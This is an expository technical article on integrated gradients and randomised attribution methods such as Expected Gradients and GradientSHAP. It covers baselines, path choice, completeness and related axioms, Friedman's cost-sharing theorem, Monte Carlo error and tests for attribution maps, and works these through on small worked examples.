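# Attribution methods that add randomness to integrated gradients

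## Integrated gradients and the two choices it leaves open

Integrated gradients (IG) explains a single output of a neural network by giving each input feature, such as a pixel in a photograph, a number for its share of that output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method, which adds up the network's gradients along a straight line from a reference input to the input under study. The numbers depend on the reference input and the path, and there is no obviously right choice for either. Some later methods therefore draw one or both at random many times and combine the results, usually by averaging.

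### Why a plain gradient is not enough

Let $F(x)$ be one output of a network, such as an image classifier's score for "goldfinch", at the input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ being explained. An attribution assigns a number $a_i$ to each feature $x_i$. For an image, these numbers form an attribution map, usually viewed as a heat map. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes finding an attribution as a problem with $d$ unknowns and only one prediction to fit, so it has infinitely many solutions. Researchers narrow the choice with axioms, which are properties that any reasonable attribution should have, but Wang and colleagues warn that a method can satisfy these axioms and still not give a useful explanation.

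The candidate that takes the least computation is the gradient, the partial derivative of $F$ with respect to each feature at $x$. In a linear model, the gradient is the list of coefficients, which an analyst would inspect anyway. In a deep network, it describes only the effect of tiny changes around $x$, and it fails where the network saturates, meaning that the output no longer responds to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. This function climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ its slope is zero, so the gradient assigns zero to the only input, although moving that input from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

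Large classifiers show the same flattening. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the score that Inception V4, an image classifier, computes as a picture gradually fades in from a reference image. The score rises sharply early on and hardly changes after that.

### The path integral

The remedy is to collect gradients all the way from a point where the output is low, and not only at the end. That starting point is the baseline $b$, an input meant to stand for missing information. A path is a continuous route $\gamma(\alpha)$ through input space, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1, $\gamma(0) = b$ and $\gamma(1) = x$. The attribution of feature $i$ along the path is

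$$a_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\,\gamma_i'(\alpha)\,d\alpha .$$

At each point the integrand multiplies the slope of $F$ in feature $i$ by the speed at which feature $i$ is moving. IG uses the straight line $\gamma(\alpha) = b + \alpha(x - b)$. The speed is then the constant $x_i - b_i$, which comes out of the integral:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)\,d\alpha .$$

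In the saturated example, with $b = 0$ and $x = 2$, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The integral is therefore 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which is the full change in output.

That agreement is no accident. Path attributions always sum to $F(x) - F(b)$, a property called completeness, and the proof takes two lines:

$$\sum_i a_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\,\gamma_i'(\alpha)\,d\alpha = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha}F\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\,d\alpha$$

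$$= F\big(\gamma(1)\big) - F\big(\gamma(0)\big) = F(x) - F(b).$$

The first line follows from the chain rule and the second from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Sundararajan and colleagues require $F$ to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, which covers networks built from ReLUs. The argument doesn't require a straight path, so completeness holds for any path and is not a reason to choose one over another.

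A small function makes all this concrete, and it will serve throughout: $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 x_2$, with explained input $x = (1, 1)$ and baseline $b = (0, 0)$. The output rises from 0 to 1. The partial derivatives are $2x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2$, and on the straight line, where both coordinates equal $\alpha$, they become $2\alpha^2$ and $\alpha^2$. Hence

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha = \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

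The two numbers sum to 1. The plain gradient at $(1,1)$ is $(2, 1)$, which has the same proportions here but sums to 3, so it does not divide up the output.

For a real network nobody can solve the integral by hand. Software replaces it with a sum over $n$ steps:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx (x_i - b_i)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\Big(b + \tfrac{k}{n}(x - b)\Big).$$

Each step requires one gradient computation. On the small function, ten steps give $(0.770, 0.385)$, which sums to 1.155, about 15% too much. A hundred steps reduce the excess to 1.5%. With ten steps, taking the gradient at the middle of each step instead of the end gives a total of 0.9975. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% on most of their networks, but used 100 to 1000 on a translation model because it was so nonlinear. They recommend comparing the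 sum of the attributions with $F(x) - F(b)$ and adding steps if the two disagree. This check is useful but partial, because errors of opposite sign on different pixels can cancel in the sum. Singhi and Kumari (2024) varied $n$ from 8 to 128 in *Strengthening Interpretability*, a reproducibility study, and complain that most earlier work overlooked the setting.

### The baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that has a near-zero score and carries no signal. They use a black picture for images and an embedding vector of zeros for text. A near-zero score alone is not enough, because an adversarial image (a picture with tiny, deliberately misleading changes) can also score zero for a class while containing plenty of signal.

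The problem comes from the factor $x_i - b_i$. When a feature has the same value in the explained input and the baseline, this factor is zero, so the feature's attribution is zero regardless of how the network uses it. For example, if we keep the same small function and explained input but move the baseline to $(1, 0)$, IG becomes $(0, 1)$, and the share of $x_1$ drops from two thirds to zero.

With a black baseline, every black pixel also gets an attribution of zero. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions*, mention a network that recognises a blackbird, where the black pixels may be what matters. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives a medical example. Suppose a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's reading is zero. With an all-zeros baseline, that reading gets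 an attribution of zero even though it would be fatal.

Giving no share to features that match the baseline is reasonable if the baseline represents missing features, but it is unclear what "missing" looks like in an image. A white baseline moves the blind spot to white pixels. The 2020 article considers several other baselines and finds a fault in each. The valid image farthest from $x$ has no blind spot, but it carries a lot of information about $x$, so it represents absence poorly. A blurred copy of $x$ favours fine detail, since smooth regions barely differ from their blurred versions. A random-noise image matches $x$ at a few pixels by chance, which leaves specks on the attribution map. The article doesn't name a best baseline, and *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) still reported no consensus.

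There may be no neutral baseline. An IG map explains the difference between the input's score and the score at $b$, so changing $b$ changes what the map explains.

### The path

The route matters just as much. If the route from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ on the small function raises $x_1$ first and then $x_2$, the output stays flat while $x_1$ moves, because $x_2$ is zero. The output rises only while $x_2$ moves, so the attribution is $(0, 1)$. Raising $x_2$ first gives $(1, 0)$. Both attributions satisfy completeness, as does the straight line's $(2/3, 1/3)$.

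Sundararajan and colleagues hoped that axioms would settle the choice of path. They claimed that path methods are the only attributions with completeness and three other properties, and that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the first claim is false as stated. It relies on a theorem from economics about sharing costs, which assumes that serving more demand never costs less. A network's output can fall, and without the economists' restriction, paths that double back also have all four properties. An additional axiom repairs the result. Lundstrom and colleagues also cite work by Lerma and Lucas that found other, less simple single paths that have all these properties and treat interchangeable features alike. The main argument left for the straight line is therefore its simplicity.

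It also has a practical defect. IG maps of images are noisy, with speckles of high attribution on background that has nothing to do with the class. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, traced part of the noise to the path itself. At any point on the line the output changes at the rate

$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha} = \sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - b_i).$$

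This sum is zero where the output is flat, but its terms need not be. Two pixels can contribute $+5$ and $-5$ at a point where the score is not changing, and both numbers go into the map. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that the gradients along the line were about ten times as large as the rate of change in the line's direction. In one example, the score had practically stopped changing from $\alpha = 0.3$ onward, while the gradients stayed large to the end. These stray contributions often don't cancel over the length of the path, because gradients at different points are correlated and keep giving the same irrelevant pixels contributions of the same sign.

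Another concern is that the gradients are computed at images interpolated between the baseline and the input. The midpoint between a black square and a photograph is a dim photograph, and the midpoint between two photographs is a double exposure. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* acknowledges that such images generally fall outside the training distribution. Because the network was not trained on them, its gradients there may reveal little about how it handles ordinary pictures.

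Some repairs involve no randomness. Guided IG, by Kapishnikov and colleagues, builds the path in steps. Each step moves only the 10% of pixels with the smallest gradients towards their final values, so that the path avoids steep regions. The steps must run in sequence, so the computation for a single image can't be parallelised, and Singhi and Kumari saw stark differences between Guided IG maps computed on a GPU and on a CPU. IG², by Zhuo and Ge, starts at the explained input and repeatedly changes it so that the network's internal representation moves closer to that of an example from another class. It uses the end point of this search as the baseline and the route the search took as the path.

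Randomised methods make the choice many times and average the results. Expected Gradients, for example, draws its baselines from the training images, so a black pixel in $x$ is not always compared with a black baseline. Other methods add noise to the explained input or vary the path. Averaging partly cancels fluctuations that differ between draws, but it does not remove contributions that all draws share, however many draws are taken. Kapishnikov and colleagues raise roughly this objection when they argue that averaging over many straight paths sidesteps the problem, since the attribution along each path still depends on the shape of the network's output surface.

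### Tests for attribution maps

Nobody knows the true attribution map of a large network, so researchers compare methods using indirect tests, and they disagree about how far to trust those tests.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the insertion and deletion tests in *RISE*. Deletion removes pixels from the image in order of attribution, highest first, and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. A good map makes the probability fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion restores pixels in the same order, and a larger area is better. Both tests depend on what replaces a missing pixel. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant value, because a good classifier can fill in small blurred patches from their surroundings. For insertion, they start from a heavily blurred copy of the image, because sharp-edged regions on a plain canvas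 can introduce false evidence. An oval patch, for example, may look like a balloon. Both tests use only the ranking of the pixels. On the small function, setting either feature to zero immediately sends the output to zero, so $(2/3, 1/3)$ and $(1/3, 2/3)$ get identical scores.

Sensitivity-n looks at the sizes of the attributions too. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed it as a generalisation of completeness. An attribution satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features, the attributions in $S$ sum to the drop in output when those features go to their baseline values:

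$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i = F(x) - F\big(x \text{ with } x_i = b_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big).$$

When $n = d$, sensitivity-$n$ is the same as completeness. For smaller $n$, it is often impossible to satisfy. In the small function, removing either feature alone reduces the output from 1 to 0, so sensitivity-1 requires attributions of $(1, 1)$, while completeness requires them to sum to 1. Experimenters therefore draw many random sets of features of a given size and report the correlation between the two sides of the equation.

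For images with human annotations, a simpler measurement is the share of total attribution that falls inside the object's outline or bounding box. The pointing game is coarser, and Petsiuk and colleagues count a hit when the highest point of the map lies inside the box. Both measurements reward a map for agreeing with the human annotation, which may differ from what the network uses. If a classifier recognises cars partly by the road under them, its map should put some attribution on the road, but this would lower the map's score. Sundararajan and colleagues give a real example, an image of a cabbage butterfly whose IG map also highlighted the leaf.

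Sensitivity-max, or max-sensitivity, concerns stability. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) introduced it as the largest change in the attribution map $a(x)$ when the input moves by at most $r$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max} = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|a(y) - a(x)\| .$$

Lower is better. For the small function, the IG map at any input is $F(x)$ split two to one. If each coordinate may move by 0.1, the worst case is $(1.1, 1.1)$, where $F = 1.331$, and the map shifts by about 0.25 in Euclidean distance. For a real network, one estimates the worst case by sampling. *DocXEval* (2026), a comparison of explanation methods for models that read documents, adds uniform noise between $-r$ and $r$ to the input $N$ times and keeps the largest change. A finite sample can miss the worst case, so this estimate tends to be too low. For a randomised method, Monte Carlo error can also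 push the estimate up, because two maps of the same input differ if every evaluation uses fresh draws, and that difference counts as instability.

A map can also have low sensitivity for bad reasons, since one that never changes scores a perfect zero. Averaging a map over nearby inputs lowers its sensitivity too. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), under certain conditions this smoothing does not make the map worse at predicting the effect of perturbations, but that accuracy is averaged over the neighbourhood of $x$, and the map may describe $x$ itself less well.

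## What an average of path attributions preserves

A method that averages path attributions draws a baseline $b$ from a baseline distribution, draws a path $\gamma$ from $b$ to $x$, integrates the gradient along that path, and repeats. With unlimited draws, feature $i$ would receive the expected value

$$\bar a_i = \mathbb{E}_{b,\gamma}\left[\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\,\gamma_i'(\alpha)\,d\alpha\right].$$

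IG is the special case with one possible baseline and one possible path, the straight line.

The small function $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2x_2$ can stand for a classifier of two-pixel images, with the white image $x = (1,1)$ as the explained input. Let the baseline be a plain grey image $(u,u)$ whose brightness $u$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The straight line from there to $x$ stays on the diagonal, where IG divides the change in output two to one:

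$$\mathrm{IG} = \Big(\tfrac{2}{3}(1-u^3),\ \tfrac{1}{3}(1-u^3)\Big).$$

The average of $u^3$ is 1/4, so the averaged attribution is $(1/2, 1/4)$. The black baseline alone gave $(2/3, 1/3)$.

Besides the baseline and the route, a method can vary the end point. If it adds noise to the input being explained, each path ends at a slightly different image. The path can also run through a layer inside the network. Write $F(x) = G(H(x))$, where $H$ computes the layer's activations and $G$ computes the output from them. As the input moves from $b$ to $x$, the activations trace a path from $H(b)$ to $H(x)$, and integrating along it gives each unit in the layer an attribution. Lundstrom and colleagues note that this inner path can double back even when the input moves in a straight line.

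Most methods average the draws, but best-of-T selection keeps only the map that scores best on a chosen metric, so the formula above does not apply to it.

### Expected completeness

Each path attribution sums to the change in output along its own path. Averaging both sides gives

$$\sum_i \bar a_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i a_i^{\gamma}\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[F(x) - F(b)\big] = F(x) - \mathbb{E}\big[F(b)\big].$$

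Expected completeness means that the attributions sum to the output at $x$ minus the average output over the baselines. In the grey-baseline example, this is $1 - 1/4 = 3/4$. The sum doesn't depend on the path, so randomising the path changes how the total is divided but not the total.

A random end point changes the total, because the first term, $F(x)$, becomes the average output over the end points. With noise added to $x$, the attributions account for the average score of the noisy copies, which may differ from $F(x)$. Moving the path into a layer doesn't change the total, since the units' attributions still sum to $G(H(x)) - G(H(b)) = F(x) - F(b)$. Murphy and Shrestha (2026) make the general point in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* that completeness is a property of the path integral, not of the space in which the path runs.

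The derivation needs the average to exist, and it can fail to exist when there is no limit on the length of the paths. Lundstrom and colleagues take $F = x_1x_2$ and paths that circle the unit square $n$ times clockwise before going straight from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. Each circuit adds 1 to the first attribution and subtracts 1 from the second, so the result is $(0.5 + n,\ 0.5 - n)$. Each path satisfies completeness, but the average doesn't exist if $n = (-2)^k$ with probability $1/2^k$ for $k = 1, 2, \ldots$, where a negative $n$ means anticlockwise circuits. Each possible value of $n$ then adds $+1$ or $-1$ to the average, so the series doesn't converge. Limiting the length of the paths prevents this when the gradient is bounded.

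Checking the sum of the attributions, as for plain IG, can show whether there are enough integration steps but not whether there are enough sampled baselines. If the software integrates each path accurately, the attributions averaged over $T$ baselines sum to $F(x)$ minus the mean output over those baselines, whether $T$ is 5 or 5000.

Averaging can also hide a feature that matters. For the model $F(x) = x$ at $x = 0.5$, with baselines 0 and 1 equally likely, the two attributions are $+0.5$ and $-0.5$. They average to zero, even though the output depends only on $x$. The same thing happens to a mid-grey pixel when half the baselines are darker and half are lighter.

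### Which other properties survive

Linearity means that if a model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. If the baselines and paths do not depend on the model $F$, each path integral is linear in $F$, and so is an average of them. Guided IG violates this condition because it uses the model's gradients to choose its path. Best-of-T selection also violates it when the metric uses the model's scores, since the best draw for one model may not be the best for another.

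Averaging path attributions preserves the dummy property, meaning that a feature that never affects the output gets zero attribution. The partial derivative for such a feature is zero everywhere, so its attribution is zero along every path and therefore on average. This holds even for paths that depend on the model.

Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to receive the same attributions. An average over input-space paths has this property if the rule for drawing the paths does not depend on the network's internals, because the formula depends on the network only through the gradient of $F$. Attributions to a layer's units do not have this property, because two networks can compute the same function through different layers.

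Suppose $F$ does not change when we swap features $i$ and $j$, and the two have equal values in $x$. With a single baseline $b$, IG satisfies symmetry by giving them equal attributions if they are also equal in $b$. They may differ in individual random baselines, but Lundstrom and colleagues prove that their average attributions are still equal if the swap leaves the baseline distribution unchanged. This is because each baseline that gives $i$ the larger attribution is then as likely as its swapped version, which gives $j$ the larger attribution.

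For $F = x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the baseline $(1,0)$ gives attributions $(0,1)$, and the baseline $(0,1)$ gives $(1,0)$. If both baselines are equally likely, the average is $(1/2, 1/2)$. If the first has probability 0.7, the average is $(0.3, 0.7)$, even though $F$ treats its inputs identically. If the paths are also random, their distribution must also stay the same when the inputs are swapped. Photographs used as baselines will often fail this condition, because pixels near the top tend to show sky and pixels near the bottom tend to show ground.

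### Friedman's theorem on mixtures of paths

Averages of path attributions keep most of the properties that make IG attractive. The converse, that only these averages have them, comes from the economics of cost sharing, where $x_i$ is the amount that customer $i$ demands and $F(x)$ is the cost of serving everyone. *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (Friedman, 2004) proved that additive ways of dividing the cost are combinations of path methods. An earlier working paper by Friedman makes clear that the combination may involve infinitely many paths.

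Lundstrom and colleagues restate the theorem with its conditions. The baseline is zero and no demand is negative. The cost function is continuously differentiable, costs nothing at zero demand, and never falls when a demand rises. Nobody's share is negative. Under these conditions, a method $A$ satisfies completeness, additivity ($A(x, F+G) = A(x,F) + A(x,G)$) and the dummy property if and only if, for each $x$, there is a probability distribution $\mu_x$ over monotone paths from 0 to $x$ such that

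$$A(x, F) = \int A^{\gamma}(x, F)\,d\mu_x(\gamma) \qquad \text{for every cost function } F.$$

Here $A^\gamma$ is the attribution along the path $\gamma$, and a path is monotone if no coordinate reverses direction along it. The distribution over paths may depend on $x$ but not on $F$. It can put all its weight on the straight line, which gives IG, or spread it evenly over the paths that switch the features on one at a time, one path for each order, which gives the Shapley value.

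The theorem allows many different attributions. On the small function, choosing between the two paths that raise one feature at a time, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, gives average attributions of $(p, 1-p)$, so any split of the output into two non-negative shares is possible.

### Why the theorem does not carry over to networks unchanged

The original uniqueness claim for path methods rested on this theorem. Lundstrom and colleagues refute the claim with $F = x_1x_2$, baseline $(0,0)$ and explained input $(1,0)$. A path that goes up to $(0,1)$, across to $(1,1)$ and down to $(1,0)$ gives the attributions $(1,-1)$. This path method satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy property and implementation invariance. $F$ never falls on the unit square when an input rises, so monotone paths give only non-negative attributions, and no mixture of them can produce $(1,-1)$. Only the economists'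 ban on negative shares excludes this path, and it makes no sense for a network.

Two later uniqueness claims fail for the same reason. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) replaced implementation invariance with affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when a feature's units change, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius. A path that first makes a full circuit of the square also satisfies affine scale invariance. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) argued that any method with linearity and affine scale invariance is the difference of two cost-sharing solutions. With a single feature, the rule "assign $F(b) - F(x)$" has both properties and always gives the wrong sign.

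The axiom of non-decreasing positivity says that if the output never falls along any monotone path from the baseline $b$ to the input $x$, no attribution may be negative. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that, for continuously differentiable functions and a fixed baseline, an attribution method satisfies this axiom, completeness, linearity and the dummy property if and only if it is a weighted average of attributions along monotone paths.

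The proof adds a linear function $\sum_i c_i x_i$ to $F$, steep enough that the sum never decreases. This is possible because the slopes of $F$ are bounded on the box between $b$ and $x$. Shifting and reflecting the coordinates to put the baseline at zero lets Friedman's theorem apply to the sum. The axioms force the linear part to contribute $c_i(x_i - b_i)$ to feature $i$, and subtracting this leaves the attribution for $F$ as a mixture over the same paths. The paper leaves open whether the original axioms, without the new one, allow anything beyond mixtures of general paths.

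ReLU networks have creases where the gradient jumps. The result extends to them if the attribution exists and almost every path in the mixture spends no time on a crease. These conditions can fail. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example $F = \max(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and explained input $(1,1)$. The straight line between them lies entirely on the crease, so the partial derivatives are undefined along it and IG does not exist. If the baseline is instead drawn uniformly from the unit square, the line follows the crease with probability zero, and the average attribution is $(1/6, 1/6)$.

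Singling out IG from these mixtures takes stronger axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that, among methods that use a single monotone path, only IG satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance. To single out IG among attribution methods in general, one of their theorems adds proportionality, which requires each input's share to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. They concede that proportionality seems more sensible for dividing costs than for explaining models, and they doubt that there is a single best attribution method. An average over paths therefore breaks none of the widely accepted axioms, and any case against it has to rest on the more debatable ones.

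All these characterisations assume a fixed baseline. For random baselines, Lundstrom and colleagues show that averaged IG satisfies adapted versions of the axioms, including expected completeness and a form of non-decreasing positivity that considers every possible baseline. They do not show that it is the only method that satisfies them.

### When a small change in the input moves the map

An attribution is Lipschitz in $x$ if, for some constant $K$, moving the input by a distance $r$ changes the attribution by at most $Kr$. Lundstrom and colleagues prove this for IG when the model's gradient is Lipschitz. If $L$ is the gradient's Lipschitz constant, $M$ is the largest absolute value of $\partial F/\partial x_i$, and $w_i$ is the width of feature $i$'s range, then $K = M + \tfrac{1}{2}w_iL$ is enough for feature $i$. Averaging IG over baselines preserves this bound, provided that the baseline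 distribution does not depend on $x$.

The guarantee can fail when the function has creases. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example $F = |x_1 - x_2|$ with baseline $(0,0)$. The attribution to $x_1$ is $-1$ at $(1, 1+\varepsilon/2)$ and $+1$ at $(1, 1-\varepsilon/2)$. These inputs are $\varepsilon$ apart and have the same output, $\varepsilon/2$, but their attributions to $x_1$ differ by 2 however small $\varepsilon$ is.

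The jump occurs because the crease runs through the baseline, so a tiny change in $x$ can move the whole line from one side to the other. If $b$ is instead uniform on the unit square, most lines start well away from the crease, and a tiny change in $x$ affects only the last part of each. Both attributions then approach $-1/6$ as $x$ approaches the crease from either side. Averaging here removes an instability specific to one baseline, but it would not do so if the distribution were concentrated on the crease.

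### Monte Carlo error and disagreement between baselines

A computer has to stop after $T$ draws. If the draws are independent and a single draw of feature $i$'s attribution has standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the sum of $T$ draws has variance $T\sigma_i^2$. Dividing the sum by $T$ divides the variance by $T^2$, so the average has standard deviation

$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{T}} .$$

Halving the Monte Carlo error takes four times as many draws, and reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many. With the grey baselines, a single draw of the attribution to $x_1$ has a standard deviation of 0.189 around its mean of 0.5. Averaging a hundred draws reduces the error to 0.019, and reducing it to 0.0019 takes ten thousand draws. At 50 gradient computations per path, ten thousand draws require half a million gradient computations for one explanation.

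Unlike Monte Carlo error, variation between baselines does not shrink with more draws. The attribution to $x_1$ is 0.67 from a black baseline, 0.58 from mid-grey and 0 from white. The standard deviation of 0.189 measures how much the attribution depends on the baseline, and it is still 0.189 after a million draws. More draws only make the estimate of the average more precise. A map with negligible Monte Carlo error can therefore be an average of very different attributions, and the averaged map alone does not show this.

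The distinction also affects how to spend a budget when both the baseline and the route are random. Let $V_b$ be the variance between the baselines' own average attributions and $V_r$ the average variance between routes from the same baseline. With $K$ baselines and $m$ routes from each, the variance of the final average is

$$\frac{V_b}{K} + \frac{V_r}{Km} .$$

Extra routes shrink only the second term. Suppose a coin flip decides which pixel to change first in the grey example. For $x_1$, $V_b$ is about 0.026 and $V_r$ about 0.069. Ten baselines with a hundred routes each leave an error of about 0.051, while a thousand baselines with one route each leave about 0.010. Both use a thousand paths, so new baselines reduce the error far more than extra routes here, even though the routes vary more than the baselines do.

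### Completeness and faithfulness

None of this establishes that the resulting map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model responds to. Haddad, Barkan and colleagues argue in *Soft Local Completeness*, a 2025 conference paper, that completeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. It isn't sufficient because almost any map, even a flat one with the same number on every pixel, can be made complete by multiplying it by $F(x) - F(b)$ and dividing by its sum. They say it isn't necessary because several well-regarded methods lack it and still do well in tests. Expected completeness is open to the same objection because it is also a single equation for the whole map.

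The other axioms are of limited help. A method that always gives every feature an equal share of $F(x) - F(b)$ is linear, symmetric and implementation-invariant and satisfies non-decreasing positivity, so only the dummy property rules it out.

Haddad and colleagues propose requiring completeness for parts of the image as well as the whole. When some pixels are blacked out, the completeness gap is the difference between the rise in the model's score above the all-black image and the sum of the attributions on the pixels still visible. In their example, a photograph of an owl keeps its score of 0.8 under three different masks. A map with no negative values can close the gap for the full image and all three masks only if it puts the entire 0.8 on the central stripe that all three masks leave visible.

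Usually no map closes every gap, so their method searches for one that makes the gaps small. For a set $\mathcal{M}$ of random masks, each leaving a set $S$ of pixels visible, its main term to minimise is

$$\frac{1}{2|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{S \in \mathcal{M}} \frac{1}{|S|}\Big(F(x_S) - F(b) - \sum_{i \in S} a_i\Big)^2,$$

where $x_S$ is the image with everything outside $S$ blacked out. On the small function, either pixel alone scores 0 and the two together score 1. Using all three non-empty sets, the best map is $(1/4, 1/4)$, which sums to 1/2. The local criterion thus gives up half of the total that IG accounts for. It also relies on the model's scores for partly blacked-out images, so the choice of baseline returns as the choice of what to put in place of a hidden pixel. Haddad and colleagues report similar trends with other replacements.

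## Averaging over baselines

The simplest way to avoid relying on one baseline is to use many and average the results. Expected Gradients does this with random examples from the training data. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to make attributions usable during training, for instance to penalise a network when neighbouring pixels get very different attributions. IG was too slow for this because it needs tens or hundreds of gradients for each image, and each additional baseline requires that many again. Expected Gradients computes one gradient per baseline.

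### One gradient per baseline

Each draw has four steps:

1. Pick a training example $b$ at random.
2. Pick a number $\alpha$ uniformly between 0 and 1, which fixes the point $b + \alpha(x - b)$ on the line from $b$ to $x$.
3. Compute the gradient of $F$ at that point.
4. Multiply each partial derivative by $x_i - b_i$.

The average over many draws estimates

$$\mathrm{EG}_i = \mathbb{E}_{b,\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)\right].$$

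One point is a poor substitute for a whole path, but the errors average out. To see why, hold $b$ fixed. The density of a uniform $\alpha$ is 1 everywhere on $[0,1]$, so the expected value of a single draw is

$$(x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)\,d\alpha,$$

which is exactly the IG attribution from $b$. Averaging over $b$ then gives the mean IG attribution over the baseline distribution. A single draw is therefore unbiased: it can be far off, but it is not too high or too low on average. A coarse grid doesn't have this property. The ten-step sum that overshot by 15% on the small function would overshoot by the same amount every time, and repeating it would not help.

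Suppose $F = x_1^2x_2$, $x = (1,1)$, and the baselines $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are equally likely. IG gives $(2/3, 1/3)$ from the baseline $(0,0)$ and $(1, 0)$ from $(0,1)$. In the second case, $x_1 = \alpha$ and $x_2 = 1$ along the path, so the slope in $x_1$ is $2\alpha$, which integrates to 1, and the second pixel gets zero because it already has its final value. The average is $(5/6, 1/6)$. Since $F$ is 0 at both baselines and 1 at $x$, expected completeness requires the averaged attributions to sum to 1, as they do.

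Individual draws can differ greatly from this. From the baseline $(0,0)$, a draw with $\alpha = 0.5$ gives $(0.5, 0.25)$, and a draw with $\alpha = 0.9$ gives $(1.62, 0.81)$. For the first pixel, a single draw has a standard deviation of 0.61, compared with 0.17 for a full path from a random baseline. But a single draw needs only one gradient, while a full path of 50 steps needs 50. With a budget of 1000 gradients, averaging 1000 single draws gives a Monte Carlo error of 0.019. Averaging 20 full paths gives an error of 0.037, because they sample only 20 baselines.

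This advantage depends on how much the baselines disagree. Let $V_b$ again be the variance between baselines, and $V_\alpha$ the average variance between points on the same path. If $n$ steps integrate a path accurately, single draws have the smaller error for the same number of gradients whenever $V_\alpha < (n-1)V_b$. In the example, $V_\alpha$ is 0.344 and $49V_b$ is 1.36, so the condition holds. When there really are only two baselines, integrating from both is better than sampling. Random draws are useful when the baselines are a training set of thousands of images.

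Single draws also make the completeness check more useful. With full paths, the check cannot detect too few baselines, but with single draws the sum of attributions is itself a noisy estimate, so a large gap suggests too few draws. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* tracks this sum for Inception V4 and finds that it settles more slowly for Expected Gradients than for IG with the same number of samples.

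Erion and colleagues found that one draw per image per training step was enough, because the errors average out over many steps. They take the baselines from the batch of images already in memory by shifting the batch, so that each image serves as the baseline for another. However, a penalty computed from unbiased attributions can still be biased. In the earlier example where attributions of $+0.5$ and $-0.5$ average to zero, each draw has an absolute value of 0.5. A penalty on the absolute values of single draws therefore also penalizes disagreement between baselines.

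Erion and colleagues tested the attributions themselves on 18 benchmarks using synthetic data with correlated features. Expected Gradients beat IG on 17 of them, mostly by small margins such as 3.731 against 3.667. Their reported p-value, $p = 7.2 \times 10^{-5}$, treats the 18 results as independent coin flips. The benchmarks are unlikely to be independent because they are variations on one masking procedure, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value indicates.

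### GradientSHAP adds noise to the input

Software libraries use different names for the method. The documentation page *Expected Gradients* for the R package innsight lists GradSHAP as another name for it. Captum, a PyTorch library, implements a method called GradientSHAP, which also adds Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ to $x$ before each draw. The line therefore runs from $b$ to $x + \varepsilon$, and the multiplier becomes $x_i + \varepsilon_i - b_i$.

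Adding noise to the end point changes the sum of the attributions, as any random end point does. For the small function, independent noise with standard deviation 0.3 on each pixel raises the average output at the end point from 1 to 1.09, so the attributions from the two baselines sum to 1.09.

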